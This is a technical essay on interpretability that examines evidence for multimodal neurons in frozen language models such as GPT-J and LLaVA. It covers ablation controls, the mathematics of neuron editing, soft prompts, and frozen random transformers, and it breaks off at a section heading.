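The experiment is consistent with GPT-J representing a dog in a simple way. Hundreds of neurons might each add a small amount to the same direction in the residual stream, and later layers might use only that direction. The support for the word would then be spread over many neurons. Dilution by attention would also make individual neurons' effects small, even if only a few neurons at each patch responded to the dog.

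### Why random neurons are a weak comparison

A drop in the noun's probability confirms that the attribution score can predict the effect of removing neurons, but it does not show that the neurons represent the object.

Random neurons also differ from top-scoring ones in ways unrelated to objects. The top neurons should all push the word's logit in the same direction, while the effects of random ones partly cancel. Suppose every neuron changed the logit by exactly 0.001, with half raising it and half lowering it. Removing 6,400 that raise it would lower the logit by 6.4, but removing 6,400 at random would typically change it by only about 0.08. The first change would be about 80 times larger, even though every neuron's effect is the same size.

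Many of the random neurons may also have been nearly inactive on the image, so zeroing them would have changed little. A fairer control would match each top neuron with one from the same layer that adds a vector of the same length to the residual stream but has a score near zero. If removing these neurons left the caption intact, the size of the disturbance could not explain why removing the top neurons changes it.

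Zero may be an abnormal value for some neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on most photographs and 2.3 on photographs of dogs. Zeroing it on a dog photograph removes the full 2.3, although only 0.3 is related to dogs. Later layers may depend on the other 2.0, so the caption could change for reasons unrelated to the dog. Setting the neuron to its average activation would remove only the 0.3. Similarly, Neo and colleagues replaced patch vectors with an average vector rather than zeros to keep their lengths close to those LLaVA normally receives. For neurons that rarely fire, the average is close to zero, so the choice hardly matters.

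It is also unclear whether Schwettmann and colleagues zeroed the neurons only at the image patches or at the text positions too. If they zeroed them at both, some of the effect may come from losing the neurons' contribution at the words "A picture of" and at the caption itself, which the attribution scores did not measure.

Removing neurons can also damage a model so badly that every word becomes less likely. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's neurons by how strongly they were activated and removed only the top five. The model then produced only end-of-sentence tokens for all ten kinds of object they tested, from dogs to pencil boxes. An experimenter who looked only at photographs of dogs would see the probability of "dog" collapse and might mistake the five neurons for ones specific to dogs.

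InstructBLIP, with its frozen language model, was much more robust. Making it collapse required removing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. But the larger ablations in GPT-J removed numbers of neurons in the same range, and Lu and colleagues chose InstructBLIP's neurons by multiplying the size of the activation by the size of a gradient, a measure close to the attribution score.

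In the published examples, GPT-J's captions did not collapse in this way. Even the last ones are grammatical, but some have lost all connection with the picture. For one image, the caption changed from "a cake with a message written on it" to "a man who is a fan of football" after 3,200 neurons were removed, and to "the day" after 6,400. By then, the ablation had removed much more than the concept of a cake, so the smaller ablations are more informative about particular concepts than the 80% drop at the end.

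### Adding noise to five neurons

Pan and colleagues disturbed far fewer neurons in LLaVA. For each noun in a caption, they took the five neurons with the highest contribution scores and added Gaussian noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, to each of their output weights. Their example is a photograph that LLaVA described as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky".

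Disturbing the neurons for "sky" led LLaVA to write a fluent caption about a tree and its leaves that did not mention the sky. Disturbing those for "leaves" produced a mostly fluent caption that did not mention leaves but did mention Homosassa, Florida. Disturbing those for "tree" made LLaVA repeat phrases about "Hamon's Garden", and disturbing those for "branches" made it produce a meaningless string of letters. Adding noise to five random neurons did not change the caption.

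This intervention is very different from the one in GPT-J, so the effect of changing five neurons here is not directly comparable to the effect of changing hundreds or thousands there. The LLaVA model in this experiment has 40 layers and a stream of 5,120 numbers, so the noise vector for one neuron has a length of about 36. Output weights in models of this size are typically around 0.02, which would give the original vector a length of between 1 and 2. The noise therefore overwhelms the neuron's contribution rather than removing it, because the neuron now adds a random vector many times longer to the stream, in proportion to its activation.

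This also explains why the random neurons had no effect. If they hardly fired on this image, the noise in their output weights was multiplied by activations near zero. The comparison shows that the selected neurons are active, which was already clear from their contribution scores. The captions that lost one noun and stayed fluent are better evidence that the neurons are related to particular words, but they come from a single photograph.

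### Testing the neurons on other objects

A more direct test would select horse neurons using one set of horse photographs, then remove them while the model captions new photographs of horses, dogs and cars. If "horse" became much less likely while "dog" and "car" did not, the neurons would be specific to horses, or at least to something horses do not share with dogs. If all three words became less likely by the same amount, the neurons would have a more general role. Schwettmann and colleagues did not run this test. They made a new list of neurons for every image, so they tested each list only on the image and word that had produced it.

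Sato and Takagi's noise experiment comes closest to this test for objects, because it also checked the captions of other images. Those captions lost their own objects far more often when the neurons were chosen by the attribution score than when they were chosen by two-stage filtering, which suggests that many of the neurons the score selects are not specific to one object.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, ran the control systematically, but for cultures rather than objects. They used multiple-choice questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups, all in English so that the neurons would not merely reflect the language of the question. The experiment had three steps:

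1. On half of the questions, record how often each neuron fires for each culture.
2. Choose 1% of the model's MLP neurons for each culture. In the researchers' own method, a neuron's score is how often it fires for its top culture minus how often it fires for the runner-up.
3. Set these neurons to zero and test the model on the other half of the questions, both for the same culture and for the others.

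In all three models tested, removing a culture's neurons hurt performance more on questions about that culture and had limited effects on the rest. This design avoids several weaknesses of the GPT-J experiment. It selected neurons using different questions from those in the test, and based the selection on when the neurons fired rather than on a prediction that removing them would change the answer. The effect on questions about other cultures also provides a control with equally selective neurons, which is more demanding than a control with random ones.

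The result makes it more plausible that a similar test would work for horses and dogs, but it doesn't replace that test. The researchers recorded activations on both the image and the text, so some of the neurons may respond to words in the question. The language models had also trained on images, so the result doesn't show whether a frozen text model has neurons this specific.

Removing neurons that do represent horses might still harm some dog captions, because the same neurons might also respond to dogs at a different strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found that, in text-only models, neurons strongly tied to one concept consistently responded to others too. Different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. Changing a neuron only within one concept's range did much less damage to other concepts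 than silencing it completely. Repeating the test with only the horse range removed would help to show whether the harm to dog captions comes from these shared neurons or from general damage to the model.

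## How editing a neuron changes the word for an image

Removing a neuron or adding noise to it can make a word disappear from a caption, but it gives no control over what appears instead. When Sato and Takagi disturbed the neurons they had found for "bear", MiniGPT-4 described a dark-haired man standing on the rocks. To choose the replacement word, Pan and colleagues rewrote the output weights of a few neurons and left the rest of the model unchanged. They did this so that a picture of a cat, for example, would produce "monkey".

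### The editing algorithm

The algorithm takes a source word, a target word and the neurons with the highest contribution scores for the source word. It treats each neuron separately:

1. Record the neuron's activation A at the last position, where the model is about to write the source word.
2. Look up the neuron's output weights v and two rows of the unembedding, w₀ for the source word and w₁ for the target word.
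3. Use a fixed number of steps of gradient descent to find a change Δ to the output weights that lowers this loss:

   L = A [(v + Δ) · w₀ − (v + Δ) · w₁] + β ‖Δ‖

4. Replace v with v + Δ in the model.

The part multiplied by A is the neuron's contribution score for the source word minus its score for the target word, so lowering it shifts the neuron's contribution towards the target word. The rest penalises the length of the change, with a weight β that the user chooses. A, w₀ and w₁ are fixed by the time the optimisation starts, so the model doesn't have to run during it. This is why Pan and colleagues can say that their method needs no gradients from the model.

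Differentiating the loss with respect to Δ gives:

∂L/∂Δ = A (w₀ − w₁) + β Δ / ‖Δ‖

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. The first term therefore pushes Δ along w₁ − w₀, and the second pulls it straight back towards zero. If Δ starts at zero, it never leaves the line through w₁ − w₀, and the finished edit is:

Δ = r (w₁ − w₀) / D

Here D is the length of w₁ − w₀, and r is how far the weights have moved. This assumes a positive activation. If A is negative, Δ points the other way, and multiplying by the negative activation reverses it again. The edit subtracts some of the source word's row and adds the same amount of the target word's row, so only r is left to optimise.

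### What limits the size of the edit

The penalty looks as though it should settle r, but it can't. Along this line, the loss is:

L(r) = L(0) − (A D − β) r

This is linear in r. If β is smaller than A D, the loss keeps falling the further the weights move, so there is no best edit. If β is larger, any move raises the loss. The penalty can therefore only slow the change or block it. In practice, the number of steps and the learning rate α limit the edit, since each step moves the weights by about α (A D − β).

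The penalty is the plain length of the edit in both the 2023 version of the paper and the final version. If it were the squared length, the pull back towards zero would grow with the size of the edit, and the loss would have a minimum at r = A D / 2β.

Ignoring the final normalising step, an edit of size r changes the gap between the two words' logits by A r D. Because r is roughly proportional to A, a neuron that fires twice as strongly shifts the gap about four times as much. The algorithm doesn't check whether the target word's logit already exceeds the source word's, so it can easily make a larger edit than necessary.

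### An example with two numbers

Suppose the stream has two numbers and the neuron's output weights are (1.5, 0.5). At an activation of 2, the neuron adds (3, 1), and everything else in the model adds (1, 1), so the final stream is (4, 2). The row for "cat" is (0.8, 0.2) and the row for "monkey" is (0.2, 1.0). Subtracting the "cat" row from the "monkey" row gives (−0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1.

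Moving the output weights a distance of 1 along this difference gives (0.9, 1.3). The neuron now adds (1.8, 2.6), so the stream becomes (2.8, 3.6):

| Word | Row of the unembedding | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.2) | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| tree | (0.6, 0.45) | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| kitten | (0.7, 0.1) | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| monkey | (0.2, 1.0) | 2.80 | 4.16 |
| ape | (0.2, 0.8) | 2.40 | 3.44 |

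Before the edit, "cat" scored 0.8 higher than "monkey". Now "monkey" scores 1.2 higher than "cat", so the gap has changed by 2, which equals A r D. The scores of words whose rows are similar to those of the two chosen words shift with them. The score for "tree" doesn't change because its row is at right angles to the edit.

The same numbers show what each kind of penalty does to the loss:

| Distance moved | Length penalty, β = 0.5 | Length penalty, β = 3 | Squared penalty, β = 0.5 |
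|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | −14 | 11 | 31 |

Only the last column has a minimum somewhere other than at zero.

### From "cat" to "monkey"

Pan and colleagues tried the method on a photograph that both LLaVA and InstructBLIP described as "a white cat sleeping in a tree". They replaced "cat" with five other words, and the target word appeared in the caption every time:

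| Target | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping in a tree |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump |
| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree |
| computer | a white computer mouse resting on a tree branch | a white computer sleeping in a tree |
| clock | three clocks in a row, starting with "a clock clockwise" | a white clock sleeping in a tree |

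In the 2023 version, LLaVA's caption for "clock" repeats the word, while the final version shows a fluent caption. The repetition could mean the edit was too strong, because the neurons may fire again later in the caption and produce "clock" each time.

InstructBLIP's captions about a sleeping clock and a sleeping computer suggest that the edit changed the word for the animal but little else, and that the model still writes "sleeping" because it represents an animal asleep in a tree. In the iPhone captions the verb changes too, perhaps because a language model that has just written "iPhone" is unlikely to write "sleeping" next, whatever the picture shows.

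The researchers edited LLaVA using a photograph of a bird on a beach, then gave the edited model two other photographs to see whether the edit carried over.

| Photograph | No edit | "bird" to "cat" | "bird" to "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach (used for the edit) | a bird walking on the beach near the water | a cat walking on the beach near the water | a horse on the beach, walking through the water and enjoying the waves |
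| Bird in a puddle | a bird, possibly a pigeon, in a puddle on a city street | a cat sitting in a puddle of water | a horse in a pond, surrounded by leaves and water |
| Waterfall | a river flowing through a rocky area | unchanged | unchanged |

(The unedited captions for the last two photographs are shortened here.)

The result for the second bird is more interesting. The edit didn't change the neurons' input weights, so it can carry over to a different bird only if some of the same neurons fire for that bird. But the edit also changed other details. The city street is missing from both edited captions, and the puddle has become a pond in one of them.

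The waterfall is an easy control. The logit for "river" may have been so far above the logit for "cat" that the caption would have stayed the same even if the edited neurons had fired and raised the "cat" logit considerably. A photograph of a dog would be a harder test, because the logit for "cat" is probably close to the highest there. The change in the "cat" logit would also be more informative than the caption.

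The main text of the 2023 version shows 12 example edits, ten for "cat" and two for "bird", and tests two of them on further photographs. It gives no success rate over a larger set of images, so the examples don't show how often the method fails or produces something like the garbled clock.

Pan and colleagues also point out that the method can only replace one token with another, but many words consist of several. If a tokenizer splits "zebra" into two pieces, the edit can promote the first, but the model has to generate the second without help from the edit. Variants of a word are also a problem, because "Cat", "cats" and "cat" can each have their own row in the unembedding. An edit away from one of them lowers the scores of the others only to the extent that their rows are similar.

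### The same weights write text

An edited neuron's new output weights apply whenever it fires, with or without an image. An edit that changes "bird" to "cat" in captions may therefore also change it in text about birds.

This is quite likely, because Pan and colleagues chose neurons that fire when the model is about to write the word. The model is also about to write "bird" after "A robin is a kind of", and its residual stream there may be similar to the one in a caption. How much damage the edit does depends on how strongly the neurons fire and how far ahead "bird" already is. If a neuron fires half as strongly as it did for the photograph, the edit shifts the gap by half as much, which might not be enough to change the word.

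Editing these neurons only at the image positions would protect the text, but it would probably stop the edit from working, because most of them are too late in the network for their output at those positions to affect the caption.

All the published edits of "cat" and "bird" described above were tested with an image in the input. InstructBLIP keeps its language model frozen during training, so the edit is the first change to that model's weights.

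### Edits that fail without the image

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, did test edited models on text alone. Their concern was the opposite one, because they wanted an edit to change the answer both with and without the image. They found that edits made with an image often didn't hold without it.

Their edits concern facts about particular things rather than single nouns. One of them changes the common name of the plant *Abutilon theophrasti* to "Rydberg's penstemon". They adapted an existing benchmark, MMKE, so that each fact had three kinds of question:

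- Text only: "What is Cher's birth name?"
- Image, with no name in the text: "What is the original name of the person in the photo?"
- Image, with the name in the text as well.

For each kind of question, the researchers ranked the language model's neurons by the contribution score that Pan and colleagues introduced. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the top 50 neurons for text-only questions and the top 50 for image questions was only 0.018, where 1 would mean identical sets. For the top 1,000, it was 0.022. The two kinds of question with an image shared about 93% of their neurons. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and image neurons was higher, at around 0.3.

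Fu and colleagues conclude that the models keep knowledge of the same thing in separate pathways for text and images. Their own method, DECODE, therefore edits the two groups of neurons one after the other. Like the earlier algorithm, it adds a learned vector to each neuron's output weights, but it lowers a different loss:

−log P(new answer | question) + λ · KL

KL measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and λ is its weight. The probability comes from running the whole model, so the edit accounts for everything after the neuron and for answers of several tokens. The logarithm flattens out as the probability approaches 1, and the researchers stopped the optimisation once the loss fell below a set value. They changed 20 neurons per group in InstructBLIP and 40 in the other two models.

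The table shows how often the edited models gave exactly the new answer, first for text-only questions and then for questions with an image:

| Method | InstructBLIP (%) | LLaVA (%) | Qwen-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 28.10 / 99.63 | 26.55 / 99.58 | 27.75 / 99.76 |
| FiNE | 68.33 / 86.46 | 92.74 / 97.01 | 79.84 / 92.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.24 / 99.39 | 99.72 / 99.98 | 98.21 / 98.83 |
| DECODE | 96.27 / 91.69 | 94.49 / 91.05 | 92.69 / 97.59 |

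SERAC has the largest gap, but this isn't evidence about neurons because SERAC stores its edits in an external memory. A classifier decides which questions to send to that memory, and SERAC fails on text-only questions that the classifier doesn't recognise. The relevant comparison is FiNE, a later neuron-editing method by Haowen Pan and others, which loses 18 points without the image in InstructBLIP and 12 in Qwen-VL, but only about four in LLaVA.

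Fine-tuning has almost no gap, so an edit can hold in both cases without targeting two groups of neurons. But it also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions more than DECODE does. The researchers compared these answers before and after each edit, on a scale where 100 means no change. Fine-tuned models scored between 0.7 and 32, while DECODE scored 45 to 56 on InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and higher on Qwen-VL. DECODE also has an advantage on text-only questions, because it used them to make the edit.

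### Side effects on text

The most useful numbers for the bird problem are in a test of which group of neurons to edit first. After the first stage only one group has changed, so the results show how far an edit to that group spreads:

| Model | Group edited | New answer, text only (%) | New answer, with image (%) | Similarity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text neurons | 88.71 | 60.70 | 57.54 |
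| InstructBLIP | Image neurons | 86.72 | 84.03 | 45.75 |
| LLaVA | Text neurons | 65.94 | 25.83 | 72.50 |
| LLaVA | Image neurons | 63.88 | 88.52 | 46.73 |

Editing only the image neurons changed the answers to 87% of the text-only questions in InstructBLIP and 64% in LLaVA. The InstructBLIP figure was slightly higher than for the questions with an image, which the edit was made for. The researchers wanted the change to spread to text, but this would be a side effect for someone who only wants to alter how a model captions photographs.

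The edits also impaired the models' answers to unrelated text. After an edit to the image neurons, similarity to the original answers was below 50 in both models, lower than after an edit to the text neurons. If images and text used separate pathways, editing the text neurons would be expected to lower similarity more. The measure does not distinguish a wrong answer from a reworded one, but an undamaged model should score close to 100, as SERAC does. The edits to the two groups may also have differed in size, because they were stopped at different values of the loss.

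When the researchers edited InstructBLIP's text neurons first and its image neurons second, the results were almost identical to those from editing the image neurons alone (86.81% and 84.01%). Either the first edit added almost nothing, or the second edit was not applied on top of the first as described.

An edit to the image neurons can greatly change the model's output without the image, even though the image and text groups barely overlap, because a neuron outside the top 1,000 for text can still fire on text. For example, if an image neuron has an activation of 3 with the image and 1 without it, an edit that adds 9 to the new answer's logit with the image will add 3 without it. That may be enough to change the answer.

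Some of the image neurons on the shortlists may fire strongly whenever the input contains image vectors. A neuron that fires very strongly can have a high contribution score for a word even if that word is far down the list of words it promotes. For a question about the Angora rabbit's country of origin, for example, the top image neuron in InstructBLIP promotes "hole", "golf" and "course".

A failed edit in the paper shows a similar problem on the text side, and what can happen when a word is split into several tokens. The edit was meant to change the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The highest-ranked text neuron promoted "war", "War", "Ward" and "Walker". It had scored well for the first token of "warbler", so editing it changed how the model handled words that begin with those letters and left the fact about the bird largely unchanged.

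### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a concept

The mathematics of the edits doesn't support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons play a decisive part in turning image features into words. The formula for Δ doesn't include the neuron's original output weights v. If a neuron that promoted punctuation fired as strongly as one that promoted "cat", it would receive the same edit, and the shift from "cat" to "monkey" would be just as large. The method requires only that the neuron is active and that its output reaches the logits.

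Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this gap between editing and locating for textual facts in GPT-J, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located each fact with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name with noise, restores the model's original internal state at one layer, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. They then edited different layers to change the fact. A layer's tracing result barely helped predict whether an edit there would succeed, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. Their experiments concern whole layers rather than single neurons, but the same explanation applies to neurons, since new information written at one point can override what the model has stored elsewhere.

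Removing 50 neurons from GPT-J did not change the first noun in any published caption. When Fu and colleagues edited only ten neurons per group, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 90% of text-only questions and 65% of those with an image. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks are different, but removing a neuron can only take away what it was already contributing, while an edit can make it contribute as much as the optimisation requires.

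The bird edit did not change when the neurons fire, so its success on a second bird is some evidence that they respond to more than one photograph. They might, however, be responding to the model already being likely to write "bird" rather than to anything in the picture. The experiment also lacks a control that makes the same edit to other neurons that fire just as strongly on the first bird but do not promote "bird". If editing those neurons also changed the caption to "cat" on both photographs, the original neurons' connection with birds would have had little to do with the result.

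## What it would mean for the neurons to exist before the projection

An edit can make a neuron write a word it had no connection with before. Training a projection might do the reverse and make a neuron fire on pictures it had no connection with before. Take GPT-J's horse neuron, unit 2019 of layer 14. Saying that it already existed in the text model could mean three things:

- Its weights existed.
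- Its effect on words existed, so it already promoted "horses" and "ponies" whenever it fired.
- Its response to the concept existed, so it already fired on text about horses, as it now does on pictures of them.

The neurons' weights certainly existed before the projection was trained, because Merullo and colleagues kept GPT-J frozen. But this is true of all of GPT-J's neurons, and it would also be true of neurons in a frozen network with random weights.

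The word lists support the claim about the neuron's effect on words. They come from the neuron's output weights and the unembedding, both of which GPT-J learned from text, and the pictures only helped to select the neuron. In 2021, before Merullo and colleagues trained a projection, anyone could have found "horses", "racing" and "ponies" in the list for unit 2019.

The claim about the neuron's response is still open because Schwettmann and colleagues report no activations on text. Their wording is also inconclusive: they write that "multimodal neurons also emerge when vision and language are learned entirely separately", and they ask whether similar neurons would "emerge" with raw pixels or a speech encoder in place of BEIT. If the neurons already responded to concepts, changing the encoder could only affect whether anyone found them.

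### What a readable word list implies about text

The word lists do provide some indirect evidence about when the neurons fire on text. In plain gradient descent, a training step on text changes a neuron's output weights v by:

Δv = −η Σ A_t g_t

Here A_t is the neuron's activation at position t, g_t is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the stream there, and η is the learning rate. Positions where the activation is zero contribute nothing. If unit 2019 had never fired on text, its output weights would have stayed essentially random, and its top ten tokens would be unrelated to each other. Since they are about horses, the neuron must have fired at positions where raising the scores of those words reduced the error, which would mostly be positions where such words came next.

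This makes it very unlikely that the neuron was inactive before the model received image inputs. But firing just before the word "horse" differs somewhat from responding to horses, because the word is likely both after "The jockey mounted his" and after "The Greeks hid in the Trojan", which isn't about a living horse. The argument is also weaker for neurons in early layers, which affect the predicted word mainly through later layers.

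### Molyneux's question

Schwettmann and colleagues begin their paper with a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688: would a blind person who gained sight immediately recognise objects they had known only by touch? Immediate recognition would suggest that people have "amodal" representations of objects, shared across the senses. They report that in a 2011 study, people who had undergone sight-restoring surgery did not recognise the objects immediately but learned to within days.

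"Multimodal Neurons in Text-Only Transformers" calls the combination of BEIT and GPT-J "the machine analogue of the Molyneux scenario", because GPT-J had never received an image and BEIT had never received text. The analogy fits the two networks well but leaves out the training of the projection. Molyneux asked about the first moment of sight, whereas by the time GPT-J captions a picture, the projection has already been trained on about 30 million image-caption pairs, counting repeats.

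LiMBeR is therefore closer to the patients a few days after surgery, except that learning could change any part of their brains but only the projection in LiMBeR. Its success shows that a system can learn to name what is in pictures without any change to its language model. That doesn't require an amodal representation of horses, because the projection might have learned a route from the look of a horse to the word that bypasses whatever GPT-J uses to process text about horses.

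A closer test of Molyneux's question would connect the two networks without captions. Gröger and colleagues built projections this way but then trained the language model on images, so their results don't answer the question for a frozen model.

### How a projection could recruit a neuron

On the rival account, GPT-J provides neurons with useful output weights, and the projection provides a new trigger for them. Let b_i be BEIT's vector for patch i and P the projection matrix, so that GPT-J receives x_i = P b_i. At each training step, the backward pass gives the gradient of the caption error L for every patch:

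g_i = ∂L/∂x_i

Plain gradient descent then changes the projection by:

ΔP = −η Σ g_i b_iᵀ

The sum runs over all patches in the batch. The effect on a single neuron is easiest to see in the first layer. Suppose a neuron there has input weights k, and ignore the normalising step. Its value before GELU is z = k · x_i, so the part of g_i that passes through this neuron is:

(∂L/∂A) GELU′(z) k

If a stronger activation would make "horse" more likely for a picture of a horse, ∂L/∂A is negative, and the step moves the patch's vector towards k as long as the slope GELU′(z) is positive. The formula doesn't depend on whether text ever produces such a vector. For neurons in later layers, the gradient also passes through the layers below, so the direction is not simply k, but the same reasoning applies.

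GELU limits which neurons training can reach. Its slope is about 1.08 at an input of 1 and 0.5 at 0, but only −0.01 at −3, so almost no gradient passes through a neuron that is far from firing. The projection is therefore more likely to learn to use neurons that its vectors happen to activate early in training, and a different random initialization might lead to different neurons.

In a toy example, the stream has two numbers and two neurons promote "horse". Neuron A has input weights (1, 0) and neuron B has (0, 1). The activations are rounded:

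| Input | Stream | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jockey mounted his" | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| "The Greeks hid in the Trojan" | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Horse picture, same response as text about horses | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Horse picture, recruited phrase neuron | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Horse picture, vector unlike any text | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The model would write "horse" for all three pictures. Decoding, activation maps and ablation could all identify neuron B as a horse neuron in the last two cases, even though its only role on text is to complete a phrase. Unit 2019 is unlikely to be such a phrase neuron, because it also promotes "ponies" and "ridden". But many other neurons in the published lists have vaguer themes, so it is harder to rule out that they are phrase neurons.

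### Soft prompts that don't read like instructions

Research on soft prompts, which are trained input vectors, shows how freely training can exploit a frozen model. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 to classify text. They also pulled each prompt towards an irrelevant text by minimising:

L(prompt) + γ · distance(prompt, embeddings of the irrelevant text)

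L is the error on the classification task, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The 62 irrelevant texts included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. After training, the researchers translated each vector into its nearest token and measured how well the words overlapped with the chosen text. These are the averages for the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters:

| Task | Accuracy without the pull (%) | Accuracy with the pull (%) | Overlap with the irrelevant text (%) |
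|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| Topic of a news story | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Kind of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt for grading film reviews translated into a line of code that limits a number to a range. Prompts pulled towards a correct description of the task did no better than those pulled towards irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and that a deep network can turn small differences between them into very different outputs. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

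The experiment makes recruitment more plausible because it shows that a frozen text model will respond usefully to vectors that no text produces. But Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their result shows that such prompts exist, not that ordinary training tends to find them.

The 2023 workshop paper *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, by Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, provides some evidence on ordinary training. They found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warn that comparing the two directly may be misleading.

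Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested the effect in a setting where they could calculate the best possible predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of coin flips, with a new random bias for each sequence, then froze it and looked for a prefix that would make it predict a coin with a bias of 0.2. A soft prompt of six vectors made its predictions optimal, which none of the 64 possible sequences of six real coin flips did. The soft prompt put the network into internal states that real inputs could not produce.

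However, even with 25 vectors, no soft prompt made the network predict optimally for a mixture of two coins, which full retraining could do. The advantage of soft prompts over real tokens may be unusually large here, because the model has only two tokens and 128 dimensions, while GPT-J has more than 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions.

A soft prompt that doesn't resemble text at the input may still produce familiar representations deeper in the model. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) therefore obtains descriptions from the model's internal representations of a prompt rather than from its nearest tokens. This approach is broadly similar to LatentLens.

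*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, an undated project page, reports that a soft prompt trained to make a model write Spanish activated almost none of the sparse-autoencoder features expected for Spanish. This is consistent with recruitment, which would produce the right output without the usual internal signs of the concept. The evidence is weak, though, because a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may fail on such unusual vectors even if the model does represent Spanish.

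### Frozen transformers that never learned language

If a frozen network with random weights can also process images usefully, then success with a frozen language model says less about concepts learned from text. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, compared the two. They froze the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and trained a new linear input layer and a new linear output layer, along with the normalisation parameters and position embeddings. For images, the input was raw pixels in patches of four by four, with no image encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent for different kinds of pretraining:

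| Pretraining of the frozen layers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Handwritten digits | Nested list operations | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 68.2 | 98.0 | 38.4 | 12.7 |
| Recalling strings of bits | 62.6 | 97.8 | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Images | 72.5 | 97.8 | 37.4 | 7.5 |
| None (random weights) | 61.7 | 91.7 | 34.3 | 9.3 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The random transformer closes almost nine-tenths of the gap between guessing and the language model's score. On handwritten digits, it scores about the same as a linear classifier applied to the pixels, and pretraining on strings of bits brings the score nearly up to the language model's. So some of the benefit of pretraining doesn't come from knowledge about the world. Language pretraining still adds 6.5 points on CIFAR-10's photographs, and Lu and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that the architecture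 alone doesn't explain the results.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) disputed another finding from the same paper, that frozen language models do as well as transformers trained fully on the new task. They attributed it to untuned learning rates. With tuned rates, pretrained transformers matched or beat transformers trained from scratch on every task, but only when the whole pretrained model was trained. Their criticism isn't directly about the gap between frozen language models and frozen random ones, though better learning rates might change that too.

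These experiments have limited relevance to GPT-J because Lu and colleagues trained the output layer. The frozen layers only had to keep the classes distinguishable, and the new output layer could learn which pattern meant "horse". In LiMBeR, the unembedding is frozen too, so the hidden state has to align with its existing row for "horse". Genewein and colleagues came closer to that situation when they froze an untrained transformer, including its output layer, and trained only a soft prompt. The network predicted coin flips nearly optimally for the sequence length used in training, but much worse on longer sequences. However, choosing between two outcomes is much easier than writing a caption, which requires GPT-J's knowledge of English.

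### What one matrix can do

The projection has much less freedom than a soft prompt tuned separately for each picture, which would have 196 × 4,096 = 802,816 adjustable numbers per picture. The projection has 4.2 million weights for about three million training images, or roughly 1.4 per image, so it can't memorise a separate trigger for each one. A trigger has to work for horses in general, including those in new photographs.

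But recruitment doesn't require memorising pictures. Writing P as its 1,024 columns gives:

x = b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₁₀₂₄p₁₀₂₄

Here b₁ to b₁₀₂₄ are the numbers in BEIT's vector for one patch, and each column p has 4,096 numbers. Training can set each column to any vector, including one unlike any that text produces. If some direction in BEIT's space indicates horses, the projection can map that direction to any vector. A single matrix therefore has ample capacity to make neurons respond to broad visual categories.

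Linearity is a stronger restriction than the number of weights. After one training step, the vector for any patch b changes by:

Δx = −η Σ g_i (b_i · b)

When the projection learns from one patch, the change affects other patches in proportion to the dot product of their BEIT vectors with that patch's vector. If horses and zebras have similar BEIT vectors, a change that makes horse patches activate "horse" neurons more strongly also affects zebra patches. The projection can therefore send related things to related places in GPT-J more easily than it can scatter them, which is why Merullo and colleagues regard a linear map as a test of similar structure. But a rough match between the two spaces might be enough for GPT-J to name the main object in a picture.

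The resemblance that Krojer and colleagues found between projected image vectors and words in context is better evidence against pure recruitment. Khashabi and colleagues had to optimize their prompts to be close to a text, whereas caption training doesn't explicitly reward image vectors for resembling fitting words in context. The resemblance appeared anyway, even with a linear projection. One likely reason is that the frozen layers already handle such vectors well, so producing them lowers the caption error. Still, a vector can resemble "horse" in context and affect the caption through some other component.

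### Experiments that would separate the accounts

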